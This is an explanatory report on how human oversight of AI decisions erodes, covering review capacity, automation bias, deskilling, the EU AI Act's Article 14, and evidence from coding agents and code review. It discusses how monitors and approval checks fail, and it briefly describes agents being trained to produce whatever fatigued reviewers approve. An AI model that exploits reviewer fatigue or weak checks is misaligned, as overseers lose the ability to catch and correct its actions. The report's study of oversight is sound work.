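# Which sectors' use of AI would first reveal a loss of meaningful human oversight

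## What is meaningful human oversight, and what would losing it look like?

Human oversight of AI is supervision by people who are able to correct the system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) defines it as supervision by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence a system's operation or its effects. Lawmakers and companies treat it as a main safeguard against bad automated decisions. That safeguard has come under strain as organisations hand work to agents, AI systems that use tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages or placing orders. People may keep the formal right to approve or stop what an agent does but lose the time, knowledge or skill to use that right. This matters beyond any single firm if the thesis of gradual disempowerment is right that people could lose influence over society step by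 step, without a sudden AI takeover.

Some sectors would probably lose meaningful human oversight before others. Software engineering, AI companies' own research, trading, customer service, logistics, defense, insurance and public administration differ in how fast they are adopting AI, how easily they can undo its decisions and what human review consists of in practice. Judging which of them would reveal the loss first requires a definition of meaningful oversight.

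### One refund, three arrangements

Suppose a customer wants $400 back from an online shop because a coffee machine arrived broken. The shop's AI agent reads the complaint, compares the photographs with the order and concludes that the shop should refuse. Under one arrangement, a clerk must approve the refusal before it goes out. Under another, the refusal goes out automatically after ten minutes unless a clerk watching the queue stops it. Under a third, no clerk sees the case, because a manager decided months ago that the agent may settle any claim under $500, must pass larger ones to a person, and must halt if it refuses more than a fifth of a day's claims.

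The clerk who approves is a human in the loop, and the clerk who watches is a human on the loop. The manager practises supervision by limits, setting boundaries and stop rules in advance without judging individual decisions. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes approving from watching by what would happen if the person were absent. It calls the approving clerk's role a gate, because without the clerk the process produces no decision, and the watching clerk's role a switch, because the refusal would reach the customer anyway. A ten-minute veto therefore differs from approval in that a decision takes effect when nobody is paying attention. The paper counts setting limits as an "anticipatory" way of being on the loop, provided people can look at how the system behaves and revise the limits. If nobody can revisit a limit, it is just part of the design, and people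 are out of the loop.

One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, chooses its route unless the driver objects, and in an emergency brakes too quickly for anyone to intervene, though the driver may have set the brakes' sensitivity beforehand.

So knowing that there is "a human in the loop" is less informative than it seems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three different jobs: preventing unintended harm in aviation, authorising consequential actions in autonomous weapons, and supplying feedback for training in machine learning. What a person can see also depends on where they are in the process. Someone who approves an agent's overall plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one step (*From Language Models to World-Acting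 Systems*, 2026). For example, a clerk who has agreed that the shop should refuse late claims will not notice that the agent read the wrong delivery date.

Approval is not always the strongest arrangement, nor are limits always the weakest. A manager who studies each week's refusals and tightens the limits may have more influence over the shop's decisions than a clerk who approves them one by one. Baum and Laux reserve "oversight", in the sense the law intends, for people in a corrective position, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) concludes that a routine approval step therefore provides no oversight. An approving clerk who reads the file and says no has still corrected something, and Baum and Laux allow that one person can play both roles.

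### What an overseer needs

Oversight is meaningful when people have the authority, information, time, skill and practical means to notice a bad AI decision and change it. Any one of these can be missing when the others are present. For example, a clerk reviewing an AI agent's decisions on damage claims may see that a refusal is wrong but lack the authority to reverse it. A clerk with that authority may be shown only the agent's recommendation and not the photographs. A clerk who has the complete files but must review 600 claims in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each. A clerk with plenty of time who has never settled a claim without the agent may not recognise shipping damage. And an expert with the authority, files and time may press "hold" after the message has already been sent, when the button no longer has any effect.

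The conditions are harder to separate in accidents. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators had working controls, but no instrument showed them directly how much cooling water was in the steam generator. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off pumps that the reactor needed. Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. By Elish's account, the pilots had enough information and time to recover from a stall by pointing the nose down, but one of them pulled it up instead. Two of the three had done most of their flying in highly automated aircraft, so faded skill is plausibly part of the explanation. It isn't the whole explanation, because neither pilot at the controls could feel what the other was doing with them, and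 the stall warning stopped at the most extreme angles, then sounded again whenever someone correctly lowered the nose.

Sterz and colleagues derive a similar list from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an effective overseer has causal power (a real ability to change the system or its effects), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help), self-control and fitting intentions. Authority and practical means belong under causal power. Information, time and skill mostly serve epistemic access, although an overseer with only a split second to use a veto lacks causal power too. Self-control and intentions are worth adding to the five conditions, because a person supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles where nothing ever happens cannot help daydreaming, and a clerk whose bonus depends on closing claims quickly may not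 want to find errors.

Sterz and colleagues also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are what make a person morally responsible for an outcome. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment consistent with this view. Participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than participants who had one. The experiment measured how overseers see their own role, not how many crashes they would prevent. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much is enough, so a loss of oversight is unlikely to have a specific date.

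### Control without approving each decision

All this concerns the person overseeing the system. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) look instead at the system and everyone around it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, they ask what it would take to satisfy a demand from the debate on autonomous weapons, that humans keep "meaningful control", and they propose two necessary conditions.

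One condition is tracking, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that if these had been different, the system would have acted differently in the matching way. Their example is an image classifier that seemed to separate wolves from huskies perfectly. Its answers were right, but it was relying on the snow in the background and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A refund agent could have the same defect if it had learnt to refuse badly spelled complaints because many fraudulent ones in its training data were badly spelled. Most of its refusals might be correct, but an honest customer who spells badly would still lose $400.

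The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what its effects may be, and that others can justifiably hold them to account for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that tracing fails if the manager a company names as responsible neither understands the system nor can change it.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve single decisions. The people whose reasons the system tracks may be designers or legislators far from the scene, which makes this account the best available case for supervision by limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the tracking to be demonstrable, but this leaves a gap, because a demonstration may no longer hold once products and customers have changed, and somebody has to be in a position to notice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues,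 2026) allows for this by dividing oversight into layers. Some people correct single outputs as they appear, others watch aggregate behaviour over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system, and others enforce legal and contractual duties. A shop that stops reading individual refusals has given up the first layer, but whether it has lost oversight depends on who remains in the other layers and what they can do.

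### What European law requires

The best-known legal version of these ideas is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In the text that the European Commission publishes as *Article 14*, providers must deliver such a system in a form that enables its overseers to do five things:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
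- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgment;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The article requires human approval of every decision only in remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the user acts on it. Even this rule allows exceptions in policing and border control. The explanatory passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Recital 73* also calls for supervision by limits, through built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override, where appropriate.

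Sterz and colleagues recognise most of their own conditions in Article 14, apart from fitting intentions, which a law can hardly require. They also find the article a loose collection that combines a very concrete stop button with a vague duty to enable understanding. Time is not among the five abilities it lists, though one might read it into Article 26(2), which requires the organisation using the system to give overseers competence, training, authority and support.

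Article 14 does not yet apply, because in July 2026 legislators postponed the high-risk rules, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the article from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Until December 2027, European organisations that keep human reviewers do so by choice or because of another rule, such as data protection law's restriction on fully automated decisions.

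### Why a signature proves little

Oversight is nominal when a person is formally responsible for checking AI decisions but in practice changes almost nothing. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for language model applications, distinguishes ceremonial sign-off from review in which people question the evidence and the reasoning. It warns that such review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to read or the output is fluent enough.

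When an AI system works well, careful and careless oversight leave the same record. Suppose two clerks each let all of last month's 2,000 refusals through, one after reading every file and finding nothing wrong, the other without reading any. Baum and Laux observe that a person who watches attentively and lets a decision pass makes no difference to that decision, but would have stopped a defective one. A required approval does have an effect, since no refusal goes out without it, but a careless approval releases the same refusal as a careful one. The difference between the clerks would show only if a refusal were defective, so approval records would not at first reveal a loss of oversight.

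*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum essay from July 2026, proposes asking whether the reviewer could still do the job without the AI. This is a good question but a demanding one, because a clerk who is bad at settling claims by hand might still see that a photograph contradicts the AI's refusal of a claim.

A signature does settle whom people will blame. Elish calls someone who takes the blame without having had control a "moral crumple zone". The human operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame for a failure, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver, who had been looking down. Much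 later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking had been disabled.

Elish grants that operators make real mistakes, but objects that attention stops at the nearest human when designers, managers and regulators often had at least as much control. Sterz and colleagues' standard implies that an operator without power or knowledge is not morally responsible, and Gaube and colleagues warn that such an arrangement creates an illusion of control. Elish works from a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so her argument does not show how common crumple zones are. It is still a reason to distrust a reviewer's name on a form as evidence of oversight, since an organisation may find that name useful even if the reviewer never catches an error.

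### Three meanings of "first"

Elish describes one case in which the operator did not end up with the blame, and it also shows why "first" is ambiguous. The Therac-25 was a computerised radiation therapy machine of the 1980s. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, it released radiation but displayed an error indicating that it had not, so the technician would repeat the dose. Elish counts six known accidents with massive overdoses. Technicians could not tell that anything was wrong unless a patient complained of pain. Nearly two years passed between the first overdose and the first public reports. Oversight was already missing when hospitals began to rely on the display, before the injuries occurred and well before outsiders learnt of them.

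A sector can be the first to lose oversight, the first to show the loss to outsiders, or the first to cause serious harm by it, and sectors may rank differently on each. How early a sector loses oversight depends largely on how quickly its decisions exceed what their reviewers can check. How early the loss shows depends on records and complaints. Anyone can read the review history of open-source code, but hardly anybody outside an AI company can see how its staff check the research their models carry out. Harm depends on the stakes and on how fully, quickly and cheaply someone can undo a decision after finding the error. A shop can refund the coffee machine a month late and apologise, but nobody can undo an air strike. Customer service might therefore lose oversight early but show it late, because each wrong refusal is too small for anyone to investigate, and the first serious harm might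 come from a sector whose reviewers were generally careful.

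## Why does human review fail, and why sooner in some sectors?

Psychologists had worked out most of the reasons people supervise machines badly long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants where automatic control handled normal running while an operator watched, ready to take over if something went wrong. She observed that designers often automated a plant because they thought the operator unreliable, yet left the operator every task they could not work out how to automate. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for excessive reliance on automation and "abuse" for automating a job without regard for how well people can do what remains of it.

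People who review AI decisions face the same difficulties across sectors. The number of decisions grows faster than the number of reviewers, and reviewers pay less attention when errors are rare, defer to the machine's answer, and lose their skills once the machine does the work. Each of these problems develops sooner in some sectors than in others.

### Too many decisions

Suppose the online shop has ten people reviewing its agent's refund decisions, each working 480 minutes a day. Together they check 960 decisions a day, spending five minutes on each. The agent's decisions then triple to 2,880 a day, and the shop hires five more reviewers. The 15 reviewers have 7,200 minutes a day, or 2.5 minutes for each decision. The shop could truthfully report that it had increased its review staff by half, even though the time for each decision had halved. It would have needed 30 reviewers to keep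 spending five minutes on each decision.

The time available for each decision is the reviewers' total time divided by the number of decisions, so it shrinks when decisions grow faster than staff. The time left for judgment can shrink even faster. If opening the file and reading the complaint takes two minutes, cutting a review from five minutes to two and a half reduces the time to think from three minutes to 30 seconds.

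The shop might instead keep the five-minute check and apply it to a random half of the decisions. Suppose 2% of decisions are bad and a proper check catches four in five of them. Before the expansion, the agent made about 19 bad decisions a day and four slipped through. Afterwards, it makes about 58. Reviewers see half of those and catch 23, so 35 slip through, nine times as many as before, although volume has only tripled. A manager who knew which decisions were risky could do better by sending only those to reviewers, as long as the agent's worst mistakes did not look like its routine cases.

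With agents, each decision may also contain more to check. Mitchell and colleagues say a conscientious overseer would have to follow the agent's written reasoning, plans, choice of tools, exchanges with other software and output. Bainbridge thought some checking was impossible in principle. A computer that follows fully specified rules can weigh more factors than a person, and weigh them faster, so nobody can confirm in real time that it is following the rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A refund clerk can check the decision itself, since anyone can compare a delivery date with a receipt, but still needs time to do it.

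### Too few errors

Reviewing gets duller as AI improves. Bainbridge cites vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention on a source for only about half an hour when very little happened. She adds that requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour limit applies most directly to a human on the loop who watches a screen. Reviewers who open a new file every few minutes have more to do, but their work starts to resemble watching if they click the same button for nearly every file.

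Suppose the shop's agent improves until only one decision in 1,000 is bad. Before the expansion, each reviewer reviewed 96 decisions a day and saw about two bad ones. Now each reviews 192 a day and sees a bad one about once a week.

The shop might reasonably welcome this, because even if the reviewers caught nothing, about three bad decisions a day would reach customers, fewer than the four that used to get past careful reviewers. Service can therefore improve while oversight disappears. But the shop is no longer protected if the agent gets worse. If a software update raised the error rate back to 2%, the agent would again make 58 bad decisions a day, and the reviewers would have spent months learning that files are nearly always fine.

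Automatic warnings help reviewers less when bad decisions are rare, because a larger share of the warnings are false. Parasuraman and Riley report that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect a system, and that designers often set alarms without considering how rare the problem is. Suppose software flags 90% of bad decisions and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. When 2% of the shop's 2,880 daily decisions are bad, it raises about 193 alarms a day, of which about 52 are real. When one in 1,000 is bad, it raises about 146, of which two or three are real. In the second case, a reviewer who dismisses every alarm is right 98% of the time, even though the software's error rates haven't changed.

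### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias can affect attentive people too. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students steered with a joystick in a simulated flying task while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges never did.

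The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, whereas students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, and only one student followed none. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%.

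Even so, students with the aid did better overall, giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 without it. An organisation that looked only at total accuracy would correctly conclude that the aid was worth having, but it would miss where the aid did harm. The aid helped with events it handled well but made responses worse where it was wrong, and those are the cases a reviewer is there to catch. The problem is not confined to students. The World Economic Forum essay on the oversight paradox mentions flight-simulator scenarios with error rates of around 55%, even though the information needed to catch the error was available.

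Holding people accountable for results can reduce automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found less of it among participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a compatible result from 52 students identifying targets in simulated combat. Students made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80%, but the difference disappeared among those held accountable.

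Professionals may be harder to influence. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots of highly computerised aircraft made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did better, but they may simply be more careful in general. Accountability presumably works by making people check, in which case it will do little for a reviewer who has 2.5 minutes.

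### Losing skill, or never acquiring it

Even a reviewer who has enough time and intends to check must know what a good decision looks like. Bainbridge explains that such knowledge fades because people can readily recall only what they use often, and because they understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. She reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from never-skilling, in which a novice never becomes good.

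There is experimental evidence for never-skilling. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. They gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant that could write complete and correct answers to both tasks. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 17% lower on average (p = 0.010) and did not finish significantly sooner. The gap was widest in debugging, the ability to find and explain errors in code, which is also the skill a reviewer of AI-written code most needs. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learnt to debug by running into more errors and fixing them alone.

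Programmers who left the AI to write or repair their code averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz, while those who asked for explanations, or only asked about concepts, averaged between 65% and 86%. The groups had two to seven members each and reflected how people chose to use the AI, so good learners may just have asked better questions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites a study by Contractor and Reves in which people who sought explanations later did as well or better without AI. The paper also warns that organisations can see what AI adds to the output of skilled people, but do not measure what happens to people still developing their skills.

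Shen and Tamkin's experiment took about an hour, so it cannot show what happens over a career. They expect agents to do more harm than their chat assistant did, because someone using an agent doesn't even have to think about what to ask. The problem also doesn't seem limited to beginners. The AI group did worse on average at every level of experience, and more than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior engineers.

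It is less clear whether experts lose skills they already have, and the best evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors, with an average of 27.6 years of experience, at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% across the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI.

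The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. It also notes that seasonal variation or a longer-term trend might explain the drop.

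A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI and 27.2% after its removal, not a significant change. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, but showed no lasting gain or loss after its removal. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that AI in early training improved doctors' later work, but it studied only six doctors.

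Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the findings disagree because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any deskilling may wear off. The experienced Norwegians had also gained nothing from the AI and perhaps never relied on it. Reviewers of AI decisions are more like the Polish doctors, because they work with AI every day and have no period without it in which to recover. Still, one observational study is weak evidence, and deskilling among experts is the least certain of the four mechanisms.

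### Overseeing agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that with AI agents these mechanisms reinforce one another, so that overseeing an agent gradually makes people worse at it. The user approves so many of the agent's requests for permission that they stop reading them closely, which the paper calls approval fatigue. Because the agent does the work, the user also loses track of where the work stands, and when something goes wrong they lack the context and practice to step in. Bainbridge noticed that such context takes time to build, and that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone whom an agent interrupts with a yes-or-no question has no such time to prepare.

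Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in training. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success, they will train agents, even without intending to, to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. This makes the next user less likely to look closely. The paper relies on other people's research and users' accounts of their own fatigue, and reports no new experiment.

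The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It responds that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. That explains why adapting would be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. Some of the paper's remedies could help them, such as having reviewers record a judgment before they see the agent's, moving them between tasks, and having them regularly work without AI. All of these take reviewers' time. If the shop's 15 reviewers spent one day in five practising on old claims, the time for each live decision would fall from 2.5 minutes to two.

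### What to compare between sectors

Six features of a sector affect how soon these mechanisms take hold, how much harm follows and whether anyone outside can tell.

| Criterion | Question to ask | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment speed | How fast is the number of AI decisions growing? | An organisation can add AI faster than it can train reviewers |
| Decisions per reviewer | How many must one person check in a day? | This sets the time available for each |
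| Time before an action takes effect | Can a person finish checking first? | A late veto changes nothing |
| Reversibility | How fully, quickly and cheaply can someone undo a decision? | Easy reversal limits harm but weakens the reason to check |
| How soon errors become known | Does it take minutes, years or forever? | Reviewers learn only from errors they hear about |
| Records open to outsiders | Can anyone else see the decisions and the reviews? | Without them a loss may stay hidden |

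Deployment speed matters as well as current workload, because a sector with few decisions per reviewer today may have far too many next year. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the risks of systems in which several agents interact.

The kind of oversight that is possible depends on how long a person has before an action takes effect. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. An aircraft cannot shut down in flight, so a person or an automatic system must stabilise it. If a failure can be left for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening. If it unfolds within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. Where no such response is possible and the consequences of failure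 are unacceptable, she concludes that people should not build the process.

Discovering errors quickly can both help and hinder human review. Reid and colleagues note that software errors surface quickly, whereas checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner and a long-range plan has no correct answer to compare it with. Quick discovery keeps reviewers informed, but it also gives developers the feedback they need to train better agents. AI may therefore spread fastest in the sectors where errors are found soonest, and produce more work than reviewers there can check. Automation can also delay discovery. Bainbridge describes control systems that compensate for a developing fault, so that operators see no trend until the fault is beyond control.

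Errors that are easy to undo do less harm, but they also give people less reason to check for them in advance. Suppose a five-minute check costs the shop $2 in wages, 2% of refusals are wrong and a check catches 80% of the wrong ones. If each wrong refusal did $400 of irreversible damage, a check would prevent $6.40 of damage on average (0.02 × 0.8 × $400) and be worth making. If the shop can correct a wrong refusal for $20, a check saves only 32 cents on average, so it makes sense to skip it.

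This reasoning holds only if somebody finds the error. Suppose one in four wrongly refused customers complains, at a cost of $20 to the shop, and the other three lose $400 each. The average damage from a wrong refusal is then $305, and each check prevents $4.88 of damage on average. But the shop bears only the cost of complaints, so a check saves it just eight cents on average, and it keeps the money of customers who don't complain. A sector with easily reversible decisions can therefore stop checking for sensible reasons and leave most of its errors uncorrected.

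An organisation has a much stronger reason to check a decision it cannot reverse, but not necessarily more time to do so. An air-defense crew cannot take back a launch, yet when it must respond to an incoming missile within seconds, it has almost no time to check a computer's recommendation to launch.

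## Do software engineers still check what AI writes and does?

Software engineers leave unusually good records of how they check AI, because their tools log the permissions they grant and the comments they write on one another's code. They are also adopting agents quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by the developer site Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers reported using AI agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, although the second survey was smaller.

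People can check what a coding agent does while it works and the code it submits afterwards. As it works, the agent runs commands, reads files and contacts other services, and it may stop to ask its user for permission. It often submits its finished code as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase. Another engineer normally reviews the pull request before anyone merges it.

Neither check can replace the other. Suppose the online shop asks an agent to repair its checkout page. The agent opens a file containing the password to the customer database and sends the contents to an outside service that helps find errors. A reviewer who read every line of the repaired page would see no sign of the leak. Only someone who looked at the agent's request to send the file could have stopped it.

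### Approving an agent's actions

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably for routine commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. A better measure of oversight is the catch rate, the share of bad actions that people stop.

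To measure this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which didn't run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

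Anthropic ran the same commands through an automated classifier that looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of them (89%) and did equally well in long and short sessions. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

The 13.6% may not hold for working engineers. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the figure in support of a product change that let the automated check replace most permission requests by default. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had none of their own projects at risk, but they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. The decline over a session is also uncertain. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures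 of 17% and 5% come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the command. Testers who clicked through quickly may have reached 50 requests more often.

The result is worrying even if it greatly overstates the problem. If engineers working on their own projects caught four times as many clearly dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve nearly half of them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the blogger Simon Willison, quotes Anthropic employees as saying that almost everyone at the company uses the automated check.

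The 97% also leaves out actions that Claude Code took without asking permission. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without asking, and Anthropic considers many of these rules broad enough to permit practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests.

### Checking the direction of the work

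The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Plans appear less often, and at a moment when the user probably has an opinion about what the agent should do. Permission requests interrupt other work, and may consist of a single line of code that takes effort to decipher. A rejected plan wasn't necessarily dangerous, since the user may only have wanted a different approach. Users who approve a plan still haven't checked its individual steps.

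Experienced users seem to rely increasingly on this broader kind of supervision, monitoring the agent and intervening rather than approving each action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an earlier study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026, found that new users let the agent act without their approval in roughly 20% of sessions, according to Blockchain News. Users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

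This may be a sensible division of attention, but part of the change may have more ordinary causes. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text in a copy published by The Greek Courier, notes that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some users may just have been changing the settings to what they had always wanted. Some of the extra interruptions may also replace refusals, because a user who has turned off permission requests can object only by interrupting.

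It is unclear how much protection the interruptions give. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they step in. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Such commands may be rarer than misunderstandings, but they are harder to interrupt. An agent may spend twenty minutes writing the wrong code, which gives the user time to notice, but it can delete a folder in less than a second.

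Longer runs make watching harder too. In the longest-running sessions in Anthropic's February study, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to a summary reposted by CFA UK, a society of investment professionals. By the end of that period, these runs exceeded the half-hour limit on attentive watching that Bainbridge cited.

### Do developers make up for it in other ways?

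A developer who approves an agent's command without reading it may have already made reading it unnecessary, for example by confining the agent to a copy of the code that contains no passwords or customer data. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes oversight as a set of improvised practices that starts when developers configure an agent and plan its work, so counting approvals alone would miss this earlier oversight.

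Wu and colleagues looked for such compensation and found none. Of the developers, 53% restricted what their agents could access, but those who gave agents more autonomy were no more likely to use this or any other safeguard, and they tended to approve more actions without close review. Among all respondents, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, and only 20% kept or audited a log of what their agents had done.

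Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Some developers may have known of an incident because they had caused it. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than others.

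The participants described their own habits. Wu and colleagues recruited them mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and did not aim for a representative sample. But people usually have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness, and the answers fit what Anthropic observed.

Agent designers can also misread users' approval habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and that designers should not treat it as a stable preference. If an agent learnt from a tired user's approvals which permissions it no longer needed to request, it would keep skipping those requests even after the user was alert again.

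Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have started with the automated check instead of permission requests, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. Users can add rules about what the agent must never do, so they now supervise it more by setting limits than by approving each action.

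Users may not be good at setting those limits in advance. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on automated review, and some wrote a policy beforehand. The policies blocked less overreach than individual approval or automated review did. Across the experiment, participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

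### Code review at one company

Engineers may take more care over code, which they can read at their own pace and which colleagues will have to work with. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens to code review when AI writes most of the code. It draws on records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each merged per month. By April 2026, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

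As output grew, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Substantive review, in which a person writes at least one comment, fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed near 50%. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The percentages seem to reflect a shortage of review capacity (the number of decisions people can check properly in a given time) rather than a loss of interest among reviewers. The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. This is nearly the same position as that of the online shop that tripled its refund decisions and increased its reviewers by half.

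For every 100 pull requests the company had before, it now had 310. If the shares above applied before and after this growth, the number with a substantive review rose from 39 to about 65, the number silently approved from 50 to around 150, and the number that nobody reviewed from 11 to about 99. The number of reviewers grew by half, so each would have commented on slightly more pull requests than before and silently approved about twice as many. Consistent with this, He and colleagues found in the individual records that the median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

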